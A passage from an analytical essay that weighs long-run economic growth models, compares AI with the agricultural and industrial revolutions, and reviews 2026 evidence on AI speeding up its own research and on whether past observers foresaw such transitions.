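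This evidence is suggestive at best. Garfinkel relied on the published graphs and did no statistical analysis. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon data are almost useless for this question. People who start farming also build more, burn more and leave different rubbish, so the number of deposits can grow faster than the population.

Garfinkel doesn't conclude that Hanson was right. Apart from a smooth acceleration, he thinks it most likely that growth in each early era was a "hard-to-characterize mess" below some rough upper limit. Climate and human evolution may have driven most population changes before farming. Farmers later grew in number by clearing land, keeping more animals and slowly improving their crops. He thinks the Industrial Revolution then changed how growth worked, perhaps by removing a barrier or creating a new feedback loop.

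### Does B have to equal 1?

Roodman replied in the comments that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Growth accelerates whenever B is above zero, and Roodman's estimate is 0.55, so evidence against a B of 1 doesn't count against him. Garfinkel accepted this and admitted that he had switched between the two definitions in his document.

The range Garfinkel found for the years before 1700 excludes 1 but includes both zero and 0.43, the lowest of Roodman's estimates. The early data are therefore compatible both with growth that doesn't accelerate and with growth that accelerates enough to produce an explosion.

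Roodman also objected to the imaginary world with a single jump. A smooth curve fitted to it would miss in long runs, too high for centuries and then too low, and Kremer had checked his own errors for this pattern. This is a fair defence of Kremer, but Roodman's own curve also misses in runs. When fitted only to data up to 1700, it implied roughly a one in ten chance of output as high as that of 1820. That isn't unlikely enough to reject the curve, but Roodman agrees that growth may be best described as speeding up in episodes.

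Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, conceded more about the data and less about the conclusion. He accepted that an error of 50 per cent in the population at AD 1 could remove the evidence for acceleration between then and 1500. To him this removes one piece of evidence, and the longer record still points towards growth speeding up. He made several further points:

- A model with three exponentials has many more adjustable numbers than a single curve, so it needs to fit much better before anyone should prefer it.
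- It fits the period after 1500 badly, although the data are best there. (Hanson ran into this problem when three terms failed.)
- If growth is smooth but subject to chance, any single history will contain fast and slow stretches, and two exponentials joined together will often seem to fit them.
- The supposed turning points fall at different times in different regions, and "intensive agriculture" may simply be the name researchers give to farming once the population starts to rise.

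Christiano saw a good reason for a jump at the start of farming. Food that people grow can increase steadily while food they find does not, so the growth rate of the total food supply rises quickly once farmed food becomes a large share of it. He found no equally simple reason for a jump at the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel had listed seven differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy, education, institutions and organised research. Christiano replied that seven causes changing independently would produce gradual change, so a jump requires an explanation of why they changed together.

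Garfinkel answered that they did change within a few centuries, and that economic historians describe causal links between them. He also thought the years after 1500 were a poor test, because crops from the Americas, such as maize and potatoes, gave the Old World a one-off boost. Neither man persuaded the other, and the data before 1500 probably can't settle the matter.

They disagree less about the future. Roodman pointed out that Hanson's separate eras lead to a forecast at least as dramatic as his own. Someone who rejects the smooth curve but accepts two past jumps must still ask whether there will be a third. Garfinkel agreed, and thought the two jumps alone should put the probability of at least one more above 50 per cent. He set no date, so the next jump could be a thousand years away. Christiano read the history as "maybe, maybe not", which he thought was enough reason for people to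 look closely at current technology instead of assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

### What survives without the smooth curve

Karnofsky, whose series relies on the loop from ideas to output to people, gives as his best guess that the past fits an accelerating curve reasonably well, though ambiguously. If better data ruled out such a curve and proved Garfinkel right, he would replace Roodman's projection with Hanson's. Even a "slow" next era in Hanson's paper, doubling every two years for twenty doublings, would last only forty years, and growth would reach physical limits soon afterwards.

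Two of his other arguments depend less on history. The first is that standard growth theory implies that full automation of research and production would make growth explode, however growth changed in the past. The second is that growth was once far slower, so it is wrong to dismiss transformative AI because growth has always been constant, whether it sped up smoothly or in separate eras. He thinks both arguments would be somewhat weaker without a smooth acceleration.

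The second argument still holds up well, but replacing Roodman's projection with Hanson's is less convincing. Karnofsky calls Hanson's extrapolation a best guess that holds only if the eras follow a regular pattern, and Garfinkel's preferred alternative has no such pattern. If early growth was irregular and the Industrial Revolution was a single change of mechanism, there is no ratio to apply to the next era.

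### Was the Industrial Revolution a break?

*Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, lists Roodman, Garfinkel and Hanson as evidence on this question and says the group has no considered view. Its one result of its own, which it calls "very crude", is that the Industrial Revolution lies almost exactly on the earlier trend when world output is plotted against doubling time on logarithmic scales. This favours Roodman, because the smooth equation would produce a straight line on such a chart, but the line before 1700 depends on the same doubtful population figures.

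Most economic historians see a break in growth, and Garfinkel knew of no prominent one who favoured a smooth acceleration. As an example, he summarised Robert Allen's account, in which trade made English wages unusually high while coal was cheap, so inventing labour-saving machines became profitable. British inventors produced a very large share of the key inventions, while China, with about thirty times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period. That is hard to explain with a theory in which more people produce more ideas.

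The awkwardness may only concern timing and place. Garfinkel noted that when Roodman reran his fitted model from 10,000 BC, growth took off before AD 1 in about a quarter of the runs. Because the model includes that much randomness, an industrial revolution could come centuries earlier or later, and first in one country rather than another, without contradicting a long-run acceleration. But a theory this flexible is very hard to test against one history.

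In the same discussion, the economic historian Anton Howes offered a way to reconcile the two views. Each invention raises output for a while and then runs out of places to spread, as tractors did once most farms had them. When these boosts come close together, total output appears to grow steadily or accelerate. The size of a boost also depends on the size of the industry it affects, so even a brilliant improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed a mostly agricultural economy. Gradual improvements in a small sector could therefore look like a sudden break once that sector became large.

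AI Impacts explains why it matters for AI whether the Industrial Revolution broke the earlier growth trend. If it did, new technology can change the growth of the whole world economy. If it followed the trend, it is much weaker evidence of that, though the trend itself gives a reason to expect more acceleration. Using both arguments at full strength counts the same event twice.

### Growth in equal steps

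All the models so far assume that growth within an era is at least exponential. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, argue that for productivity even this is too fast. (The first of them is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones whose theory makes progress depend on population growth.) They study total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital doesn't explain. Economists usually assume that it rises by a steady percentage:

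productivity next year = productivity this year × (1 + g)

In the additive model it rises by a steady amount:

productivity next year = productivity this year + b

If American productivity in 1947 is set to 1, then b is about 0.025 and growth starts at 2.5 per cent a year. After forty years productivity has doubled but the yearly increase is the same size, so growth is 1.25 per cent, and after sixty years it is 1 per cent. In the earlier equation, B is −1, because the growth rate halves each time productivity doubles.

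Jones and colleagues fitted both models to data from 1947 to 1983 and used them to forecast 1984 to 2019. The exponential model forecast far too much growth, while the additive one stayed close to the actual figures. If growth is additive, the productivity slowdown that has puzzled economists is expected, because equal increases are a shrinking percentage of a rising total. Using data going back to 1890, they found that someone who started out strongly favouring the exponential model should have become almost certain of the additive one by 2022. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60 per cent larger than the additive model's.

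They don't claim that the additive model is exactly right, and a curve that bends upwards less than an exponential might fit as well. Output can also grow faster than productivity if people accumulate capital or the population rises. But the result weakens the case for treating steady exponential growth as the cautious assumption.

The additive model allows for eras because the size of the step can change. In the United States, the step roughly tripled in the 1930s and 1940s and has stayed near that level since. An earlier version of Philippon's work, which followed Britain from 1600, placed breaks in the late seventeenth century and around 1830. Neither model could forecast the American break from earlier data. Ninety years of equal steps therefore don't rule out another break, and the additive model can't be used to predict when one will come. A tripling is also much smaller than Hanson's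 hundredfold speed-up.

### What would count against each model

Better archaeology could narrow the dispute about the years before 1500, but growth over the next few decades will probably be a stronger test of these models.

| Model | Account of the past | Prediction | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerating curve (Roodman) | Growth rose with the size of the economy; farming and industry were fluctuations around the curve | Explosive growth around the middle of this century | Growth near 3 per cent through another doubling or two; reliable early data with no rise in growth from 5000 BC to 1500 |
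| A loop of ideas and people (Davidson) | Growth accelerated until richer people had fewer children, from about 1880 | No further acceleration unless AI systems take the place of the missing people | AI that does most research and production without any acceleration |
| Separate exponential eras (Hanson) | Steady growth within each era, with a hundredfold speed-up between eras | A jump within about a century to a doubling time of days or weeks | No jump after 16 industrial doublings; a jump of only a few times; a continued slowdown, which already counts against his preferred version |
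| Irregular growth, then a change of mechanism (Garfinkel) | No clear trend before about 1500, then one transition to industrial growth | Another jump is possible, at no particular date or size | Reliable early data in which world growth rises over thousands of years before 1500 |
| Equal steps (Jones and colleagues) | Productivity rose by the same amount each year, and the amount changed only rarely | American productivity growth drifts below 1 per cent a year unless another break comes | Decades of growth at a constant percentage, with the yearly step getting steadily larger |

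## Comparing AI with farming and industrialisation

None of these growth models can show whether AI would cause another jump in growth. People who expect one usually compare AI with farming and industry, and how much that comparison supports depends on what the three have in common. If AI had an equally large effect but worked quite differently, the precedents would show only that changes of this size can happen. A forecaster who uses them to predict how quickly AI will change the economy, or how ordinary people will fare, also needs to show that the causes are similar.

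Farming and industry each relieved a shortage that had held back almost everything else. Farmers could get far more food from a hectare than foragers could. Coal then gave people heat and power that no longer depended on how fast trees grew. The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that by 1850, replacing the coal burned in England and Wales with wood would have taken a forest one and a half times the size of the two countries. AI would belong with farming and industry if it made mental work plentiful, since that work has so far come almost entirely from people, who take about twenty years to raise and educate.

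Electricity and computers changed nearly every industry, yet American income per person kept growing at about the same rate as before. So a technology can be useful everywhere without removing the limit on growth, and AI might be another such technology.

### A slow start in Britain

Even if Britain had kept national output figures during the early Industrial Revolution, someone reading them at the time could easily have missed the change. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley (1992) estimated that British output per person hardly grew between 1760 and 1780, then grew by about 0.4 per cent a year until 1801 and 0.5 per cent until 1831. At 0.5 per cent, incomes take 140 years to double. Earlier historians had thought growth was about three times as fast.

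The new industries grew quickly, but they were small. Crafts put cotton at 2.6 per cent of British industrial output in 1770, so even if it grew by 10 per cent a year, it would have added only about a quarter of a percentage point to industrial growth. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Crafts (2004) found that steam added almost nothing to labour productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked after 1850, at about 0.4 percentage points a year.

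Industry then took most of two centuries to reach the rest of the world. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies and found that countries adopted them, on average, 45 years after their invention, though they adopted newer ones sooner. Farming spread across Europe at about a kilometre a year, and ancient DNA indicates that it travelled largely with migrating farmers, who replaced or absorbed the foragers they met. A company can release AI software in most countries on the same day, but people still need time to find uses for it and reorganise their work, which was also the slow part of adopting steam.

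### Who gained, and when

The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) called the decades in which British workers gained little from industry "Engels' pause". Friedrich Engels described the misery of Manchester in 1845, just as the pause was ending.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | up 46% | up 12% |
| 1840–1900 | up 90% | up 123% |

Allen attributed the pause to a shortage of capital. The new machines were worth buying, but there was too little saving to pay for them, so the rate of profit doubled and the owners of capital took most of the gains. They reinvested much of this income. By the middle of the century, capital was no longer scarce, and employers competed for workers to use it.

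Crafts (2022) disagreed. Using newer data, he found that labour's share of national income had changed little. He argued that wages rose slowly mainly because productivity did, and because the things workers bought rose in price faster than the things they made. He concluded that economists should look elsewhere for a case in which labour-saving technology greatly reduced labour's share.

In both accounts, workers waited a long time for higher pay, and many in the cities died before it came. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney (1998) estimated that life expectancy at birth in the large provincial cities fell to about 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, compared with about 41 in the country as a whole.

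If Allen is right, the pause in wage growth ended because people were still needed to run the machines, so more machines meant more demand for labour. That would no longer hold if AI could do nearly every job. The optimistic lesson from Britain, that wages eventually catch up, therefore applies best to AI that falls short of replacing workers.

Early farmers seem to have fared worse than the foragers before them. *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), edited by Mark Cohen and George Armelagos, collected studies of skeletons from about twenty regions. Most found more signs of infection and poor nutrition after people took up farming. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, Armelagos and his colleagues compared burials from before and after maize became a staple. The farmers had about 50 per cent more defects in tooth enamel, which are a sign of illness or hunger in childhood. They also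 had four times as many of the bone changes usually put down to anaemia. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. The first farmers were nearly 4 centimetres shorter than earlier foragers, after allowing for genes.

James Wood and colleagues (1992) objected that the dead are a poor sample of the living. Bones take a long time to react to disease, so someone who dies quickly leaves an unmarked skeleton, while someone who survives for years leaves a damaged one. More damaged skeletons in a cemetery could therefore mean that people were surviving illnesses that would once have killed them.

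Ages at death are also misleading because their average falls when a population grows, even if life expectancy stays the same. Suppose half of all children die at two and everyone else lives to 50, so life expectancy is 26. If births double every fifty years, about twice as many people die at two as at 50 each year, and the average age at death is about 18. At Dickson Mounds, estimated life expectancy fell by a similar amount, from 26 to 19 years, when farming intensified. Early farming populations rarely grew as fast as in this example, but they did grow, so some of the apparent decline in health is an illusion. The fall in adult height is harder to explain this way. The evidence that farming worsened health is still good, but weaker than the number of damaged skeletons suggests.

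| | Farming | Industry | AI, if it belongs with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| What became plentiful | Food from each hectare | Energy and mechanical work | Mental work |
| Time to develop where it began | Two or three thousand years for cereals | 60 to 80 years before output per person grew by 1 per cent a year | Unknown |
| How it spread | With migrating farmers, over thousands of years | Through trade, empire and imitation, over about two centuries | By copying software, as fast as people find uses for it |
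| Early effect on ordinary lives | More people, probably in worse health | Two generations of slow wage growth | Too early to tell |

In both cases total output rose long before most people were clearly better off. The same could happen with AI.

### If software can do research

The strongest reason to rank AI alongside farming and industry is that it might restart the loop in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas. Doing existing work more cheaply would not be enough. A World Economic Forum podcast summarises the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey's point that efficiency gains alone would never have led from the Industrial Revolution to antibiotics or motor vehicles, which had to be invented.

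Davidson uses this to argue that world output could grow by more than 30 per cent a year before 2100. Today, if a country doubles its machines but not its workers, output rises by only about a quarter, because there is nobody to run the extra machines. Further investment therefore adds less and less output. If AI and robots could do every job at a lower cost than people, investment could expand the workforce as well, and doubling the machines would double output.

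An example with fairly ordinary numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose machines can do all the work. Each year the economy produces output worth a third of the value of its machines, invests a quarter of that output, and loses 5 per cent of the machines to wear.

growth = (1/4 × 1/3) − 5% = 3.3% a year

If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 11.7 per cent. If output per machine doubles again, growth reaches 28 per cent. The economy also has more AI systems to do research, so the next improvement arrives sooner. Ideas may keep getting harder to find, but in Davidson's models research effort grows faster than the difficulty, as long as AI can replace researchers.

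Davidson's argument does not require AI to replace people perfectly. In many growth models, it is enough that some amount of capital, perhaps a very large amount, could do any worker's job. But automation has to keep spreading, because automating a single batch of tasks raises growth only temporarily. Davidson concludes that growth above 30 per cent would require AI that greatly speeds up automation across production, research and the introduction of new technology.

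The obvious objection is that no large economy has ever grown at 30 per cent a year. China averaged 9.5 per cent from 1979 to 2018, and it was copying technology from elsewhere. Davidson replies that growth rates of 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent in 1900 were also unprecedented at the time. The figure for 1400 rests on the doubtful population data that Garfinkel criticised, but even without it, growth has clearly risen above its earlier range at least once.

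All the growth experts in the best survey he could find thought it 90 per cent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average until 2100. The organisers had shown them data only for the twentieth century and had not mentioned AI, so we can infer little from their answers about what they would expect if machines could do research.

Davidson puts the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving this century at more than 30 per cent, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third. Multiplying the two gives his overall figure of more than 10 per cent. If such AI doesn't arrive, he expects growth to slow as population growth fades.

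### Nordhaus's tests

If AI were about to transform growth, there might be early signs in economic statistics. Nordhaus (2021) looked for these signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He mainly asked whether information technology, whose price has fallen enormously, can replace other inputs or only helps people use them. If it easily replaces workers and ordinary machines, firms should spend a growing share of their money on it, and the economy's growth should move towards the faster growth of computing. Otherwise, that share should shrink as the technology gets cheaper, much as food's share of household spending fell when farming became more productive.

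Most of his tests were negative, including the one for faster productivity growth. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that any take-off was about a century away. Davidson accepted the lack of signs as a reason to doubt explosive growth within a couple of decades of 2021, but not as a reason to doubt it later.

Britain's slow start partly supports him. A statistician who ran the same tests in 1790 would have found output per person growing at 0.4 per cent a year and an exciting but tiny cotton industry. But one could defend any forecast this way, so the comparison limits what a negative test can rule out but provides no evidence that AI resembles cotton in 1790.

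### Bottlenecks

Suppose a research project has ten steps that take a month each. If AI does nine of them instantly, the project still takes a month. It is ten times faster, but no further improvement in AI will speed it up unless AI can also do the remaining step. In general,

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the work that AI cannot speed up.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) built a model of the whole economy in which growth depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. Examples might include clinical trials, building permits, or care that patients want a person to provide. As everything else gets cheaper, these tasks take up a larger share of spending, which is why decades of automation have not made growth accelerate.

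Davidson grants that widespread automation could leave growth well below 30 per cent. But he argues that people may eventually automate the essential tasks, or reorganise work to do without them. He also argues that the rewards for removing a bottleneck would be enormous, that only one country would need to remove it, and that even partial automation could raise growth for a time. He thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that some bottleneck would keep growth under 30 per cent, but adds that he spent very little time on the question.

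The objection seems strongest against the 30 per cent claim and weaker against the claim of a large acceleration. Even if AI could speed up only four-fifths of the work, research could still go five times as fast, which would be a bigger change than anything in the growth statistics since 1800.

### Evidence from 2026

AI research is the obvious place to look for the loop, because AI companies readily use their own products and can try out a new algorithm without building factories. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no extra researchers or computing power. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI systems. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on this index than its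 predecessor.

The calculation follows one extra point around the loop:

1. A model that is one point better raises research effort by some percentage, which nobody has measured well.
2. In the past, 1 per cent more research effort has gone with about 1 per cent more efficient algorithms. Both roughly tripled each year.
3. Algorithms that are 1 per cent more efficient raise capability by about 0.065 points.

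Research effort has to rise by about 15 per cent for the last step to produce a full new point, because 15 × 0.065 is roughly 1. If it rises by more, each improvement leads to a bigger one. If it rises by less, the improvements get smaller and die out unless people add more computing power or staff.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from the 16 points gained since February 2025 and the fourfold rise in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported from using Claude. This comes to 9 per cent a point, compounded, so the feedback was not yet strong enough. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the true number lower still.

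But the result depends heavily on rough inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. If that estimate is used and the rest is unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent and the loop would already be past it. The 9 per cent is also an average. If staff had gained all of the fourfold improvement over the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17 per cent. By contrast, technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would lower the average to 4 per cent at most. Cunningham and colleagues say the feedback appears to be getting stronger, and two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

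AI research has bottlenecks too. Leading companies spend most of their research computing on experiments, and AI agents that think of more experiments still need chips to run them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate how far research labour can make up for a shortage of chips, but the answer depends on how the model is set up. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) argues that AI agents should do well where they can test ideas cheaply, such as finding better ways to prompt a model, but should struggle with the main training stage, where finding out whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive.

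Partial success could bring only a temporary speed-up. For example, if two parts of the training process each use half the computing power, and AI cuts one part's use to almost nothing, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures from inside a company. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that staff delegate a growing share of AI development to AI, but that no system can yet design and build its successor on its own. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Its own models made these ratings, and people still supervised the work. It also reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

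The two findings are consistent. If a quarter of the work became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about a third faster. AI can therefore lead a large and rising share of research while speeding it up only modestly, at least until that share gets much closer to all of it.

Outside the AI companies, change has been slower. On the same question in a US Census Bureau survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. At that rate, half of all firms would be using it in a little under five years. A firm can also count as using AI without changing much. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and others (2026). Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their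 firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. That is just under half a per cent a year, close to the growth of British output per person in the first decades of the nineteenth century.

Cunningham and colleagues explain how both sets of evidence could continue to hold. AI might rapidly improve at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as improving code or proving theorems, without getting much better at messier work. Progress in algorithms would then accelerate while the wider economy grew about as before. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a breakthrough in how AI learns could make a narrow acceleration broad. A transition comparable to farming or industrialisation would need a broad acceleration.

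### A decade, several decades or two centuries

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the mental work done by AI grows more than five hundred times as fast. Once AI systems did as much research as people, humans would soon be doing only a small part of the total, even if AI's work grew much more slowly than it does now. The argument still holds if returns diminish considerably, because it doesn't depend on ten times the research bringing ten times the progress.

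It has less room for steps that take a fixed time. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however many AI systems work on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse can reply that AI could design better experiments, run many more of them in parallel and replace some with simulations. That reply works well for materials or software, but less well for medicine or anything that depends on how people behave over a lifetime.

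In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even if a century's worth of inventions arrived in ten years, daily life would change more slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products from it, and the much slower process of people and organisations learning to use those products. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around small motors instead of one big steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but still expect it to have large effects, over decades and with people in control of the process.

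The 2026 figures for firms support their argument so far. It is weaker inside the AI companies, where engineers changed how they work within a year or two and where the loop could close even if nobody else adopted the technology. The argument also depends on people doing the reorganising. If an AI system could run a business, a new firm could be built around it from the start, without waiting for managers in existing firms to change their habits.

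Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their disagreement with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. In a joint statement in November 2025, both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. Much of the dispute is therefore about how close that kind of AI is, rather than what would follow from it.

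Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, uses the Industrial Revolution to argue for a longer view of AI. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that people there use "long term" to mean about two years, while he thinks of 200, according to Briefly's *'Sapiens' author warns AI's real timeline is 200 years*, a summary of a Business Insider report. He argued that industry's deepest consequences took generations to emerge, through social and political upheavals. He added that we could not yet know the effects of the AI systems already released, even if nobody developed AI any further.

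Harari also thinks there is very little time to act. In his main session at Davos, the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he warned leaders that in ten years it would be too late to decide whether AI systems should function as persons in courts and financial markets. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said that after the wrong decisions, control of the world could pass to something else "within a very short time". These views are compatible, since a decision made in one decade can have effects for two centuries.

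They fit less well with his reason for thinking AI is new. He told The Nerve that people usually compare AI with earlier technologies to play it down, and that AI differs from the printing press and the atom bomb because it can make decisions by itself. But industry took generations to have its effects largely because people had to make all the decisions, build the institutions and replace one another in office. The more AI acts on its own, the less reason we have to expect its effects to take as long as the steam engine's. Harari's best defence is that societies still consist of people, who would go on adapting long after the machines had changed.

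The statistician Cosma Shalizi and the economist Brad DeLong place the great break in the past. In a 2010 post, Shalizi wrote that "The Singularity has happened; we call it 'the industrial revolution'" and that it was over by the end of 1918. He found all the features that people expect of a future Singularity in the nineteenth century. Technology grew in ways that even geniuses could not predict, railways and telegraphs removed old limits of distance, and markets and bureaucracies became vast information-processing systems that treated people as parts.

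DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, adds an economic reason. Before about 1800, economies changed little over a century. Since then, economic change has driven the rest of history. In the richest places, people no longer have to spend most of their lives producing food, clothing and shelter. A society can escape that necessity only once, so even very fast growth from AI might matter less to ordinary people than the growth that ended hunger and cold.

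A break in the nineteenth century is not evidence against another in the twenty-first, and people who expect one already count the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. The escape from necessity is also far from complete. DeLong noted in 2013 that only a tenth of the world's people lived in countries with an average income above $20,000 a year, so faster growth could still extend that escape to billions more. In rich societies, where machines now produce most of the necessities, he says people do research, teach, care for one another, entertain, and manage the complicated exchange of symbols that coordinates everyone's work. Much of this is mental work, which industrialisation left to people and AI companies are now trying to automate.

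## Judging the claim that people cannot foresee the consequences

Writers who compare AI with farming and industry often add that people living through those changes had no idea what was coming, and that people today can't foresee the consequences of AI any better. Some argue this from history, others from evolution (minds formed in small foraging bands aren't suited to modern technology) and others from psychology (people underestimate accelerating growth). Each argument needs its own evidence. For example, if Adam Smith missed the Industrial Revolution because he had no national statistics, his mistake isn't evidence of a limit in the human mind.

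### What Smith, Malthus and Ricardo missed

Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, seven years after Watt patented his steam engine. Thomas Malthus's essay on population followed in 1798 and David Ricardo's *Principles* in 1817. All three lived in Britain as it industrialised, yet they expected growth to end. E. A. Wrigley explains why in an article for VoxEU. Labour and capital could increase indefinitely, but land could not, and land supplied food and almost every raw material. Even iron depended on land, because smelters burned charcoal made from wood. To produce more, people would have to farm worse land or work the same land harder, so wages and profits would eventually fall. Ricardo thought "the laws of nature" would make this condition permanent. Malthus argued, in Wrigley's (2003) summary, that an unchecked population tends to grow by multiplication, while the food supply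 can at best grow by addition.

Between the censuses of 1801 and 1901, the population of England and Wales rose from about 9 million to more than 32 million, and real wages rose as well.

Wrigley's energy figures make the mistake more surprising. Coal already supplied 61 per cent of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1750s and 79 per cent in the first decade of the nineteenth century. The economists were heating their own houses with the fuel that would free the economy from the limits of land. But coal at first replaced only firewood, and muscle still did most of the mechanical work until steam engines could turn heat into motion. Because steam spread slowly and output per person hardly grew, the theory fitted nearly everything that Smith or Ricardo could observe.

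The economists' forecast also fitted the past. Wrigley argues that they correctly described earlier periods of industrial advance, according to *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, a Times Higher Education review of his work. The obvious example was the Dutch Republic, which grew rich in the seventeenth century and then stalled. So they made a reasonable forecast from similar cases, and it failed because the next case was different. That should worry anyone who forecasts AI from past technologies, including those who expect it to follow the pattern of farming and industry.

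It is less clear how firmly they held the forecast. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, they thought growth would inevitably end but accepted that trade and technical progress might postpone it. In *The Classical Theory of Economic Growth*, the economist Donald Harris notes a dispute over how much weight Ricardo gave it. The forecast was politically useful because it cast landlords as the obstacle to growth. Foreign trade was the one effective remedy, and landlords supported the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports. Ricardo also got an important consequence right. In 1821, in the middle of the decades when British wages lagged behind output, he added a chapter on machinery to his book, withdrew his earlier view and argued that new machines could harm workers.

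Other contemporaries made better predictions. Malthus wrote his essay partly against the Marquis de Condorcet, who had argued that people would choose to have fewer children once they cared more about those children's happiness than about their number. Something like this eventually happened, and it broke the link between output and population. In a poem of 1791, the physician Erasmus Darwin predicted that steam would soon move barges, road vehicles and flying machines. Robert Owen, who ran a cotton mill, warned in 1815 that the spread of manufacturing would change people's character, and called for laws to limit the damage. But good guesses are easy to pick out in hindsight, and a reader in 1800 had no obvious way of knowing that Condorcet was a better guide to birth rates than Malthus.

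### Naming the revolution

Observers recognised the Industrial Revolution while much of it was still to come, although people sometimes cite the term's late arrival as evidence that nobody noticed it. The term became standard in English only after the historian Arnold Toynbee's Oxford lectures were published in 1884, more than a century after Watt's patent. But the French diplomat Louis-Guillaume Otto wrote in 1799 that an industrial revolution had begun in France. The economist Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui applied the phrase to Britain in 1837, and Engels used it in 1845, before steam had made its largest contribution to British productivity.

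Wrigley thinks Karl Marx's generation was the first to understand that output was rising fast and would probably keep rising. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Engels also argued from a timeline, writing that in scarcely a hundred years the owners of industry had created greater productive forces than all earlier generations together. They predicted that industrial workers would sink deeper into poverty and overthrow those owners. But British real wages more than doubled by 1900, and the large communist revolutions came in Russia and China, where most people still farmed. Marx recognised the transition to rapid growth when it was only halfway through, but he was largely wrong about what it would lead to.

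Ian Morris makes a stronger claim about people who lived before the transition. He told 80,000 Hours that plenty of past writing about the future survives, and that on the whole its writers "can't imagine what the questions are" that would lead them to a world like ours. He was speaking of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries and named no examples, but later books offer a partial test of his claim. In Louis-Sébastien Mercier's novel *The Year 2440* (1771), a man wakes in a Paris with better laws, cleaner streets and no slavery in the colonies. France still has a king, and machines have changed hardly anything. Mercier considered how people could be governed more justly, but not what they might do with far more energy.

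Morris's remark fits Francis Bacon less well. His *New Atlantis* (1627) describes a state-funded research institute whose staff work on extending life, making new materials, artificial flight and carrying sound over distances. Bacon asked what would happen if a society organised invention, which turned out to be one of the right questions, although he did not foresee coal or factories.

The first farmers left no record of what they expected, since writing began about six thousand years after farming did. We can safely guess that none of them foresaw kings or taxes, but we infer this from how slowly farming developed, and slowness is the feature AI is least likely to share.

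### Stone Age minds

The biologist E. O. Wilson gave the evolutionary argument its best-known form at a public discussion in 2009, when he said that humanity's real problem was its combination of "Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology". The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides developed a theory that could support his remark. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) and later work, they argued that the mind consists of many specialised programs, each of which evolved by natural selection to solve a problem that foragers faced repeatedly, such as choosing a mate or spotting a cheat. They concluded that "our modern skulls house a Stone Age mind", because a complex program depends on many genes working together and so takes thousands of generations to evolve. Only about 460 generations have passed since farming began, and about ten since industry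 did.

The timeline is therefore a premise of this argument. Cosmides and Tooby say that our ancestors spent over 99 per cent of their evolutionary history as foragers. Their figure must include earlier human species, because the figure for *Homo sapiens* alone is about 96 per cent, but the difference hardly matters to their case.

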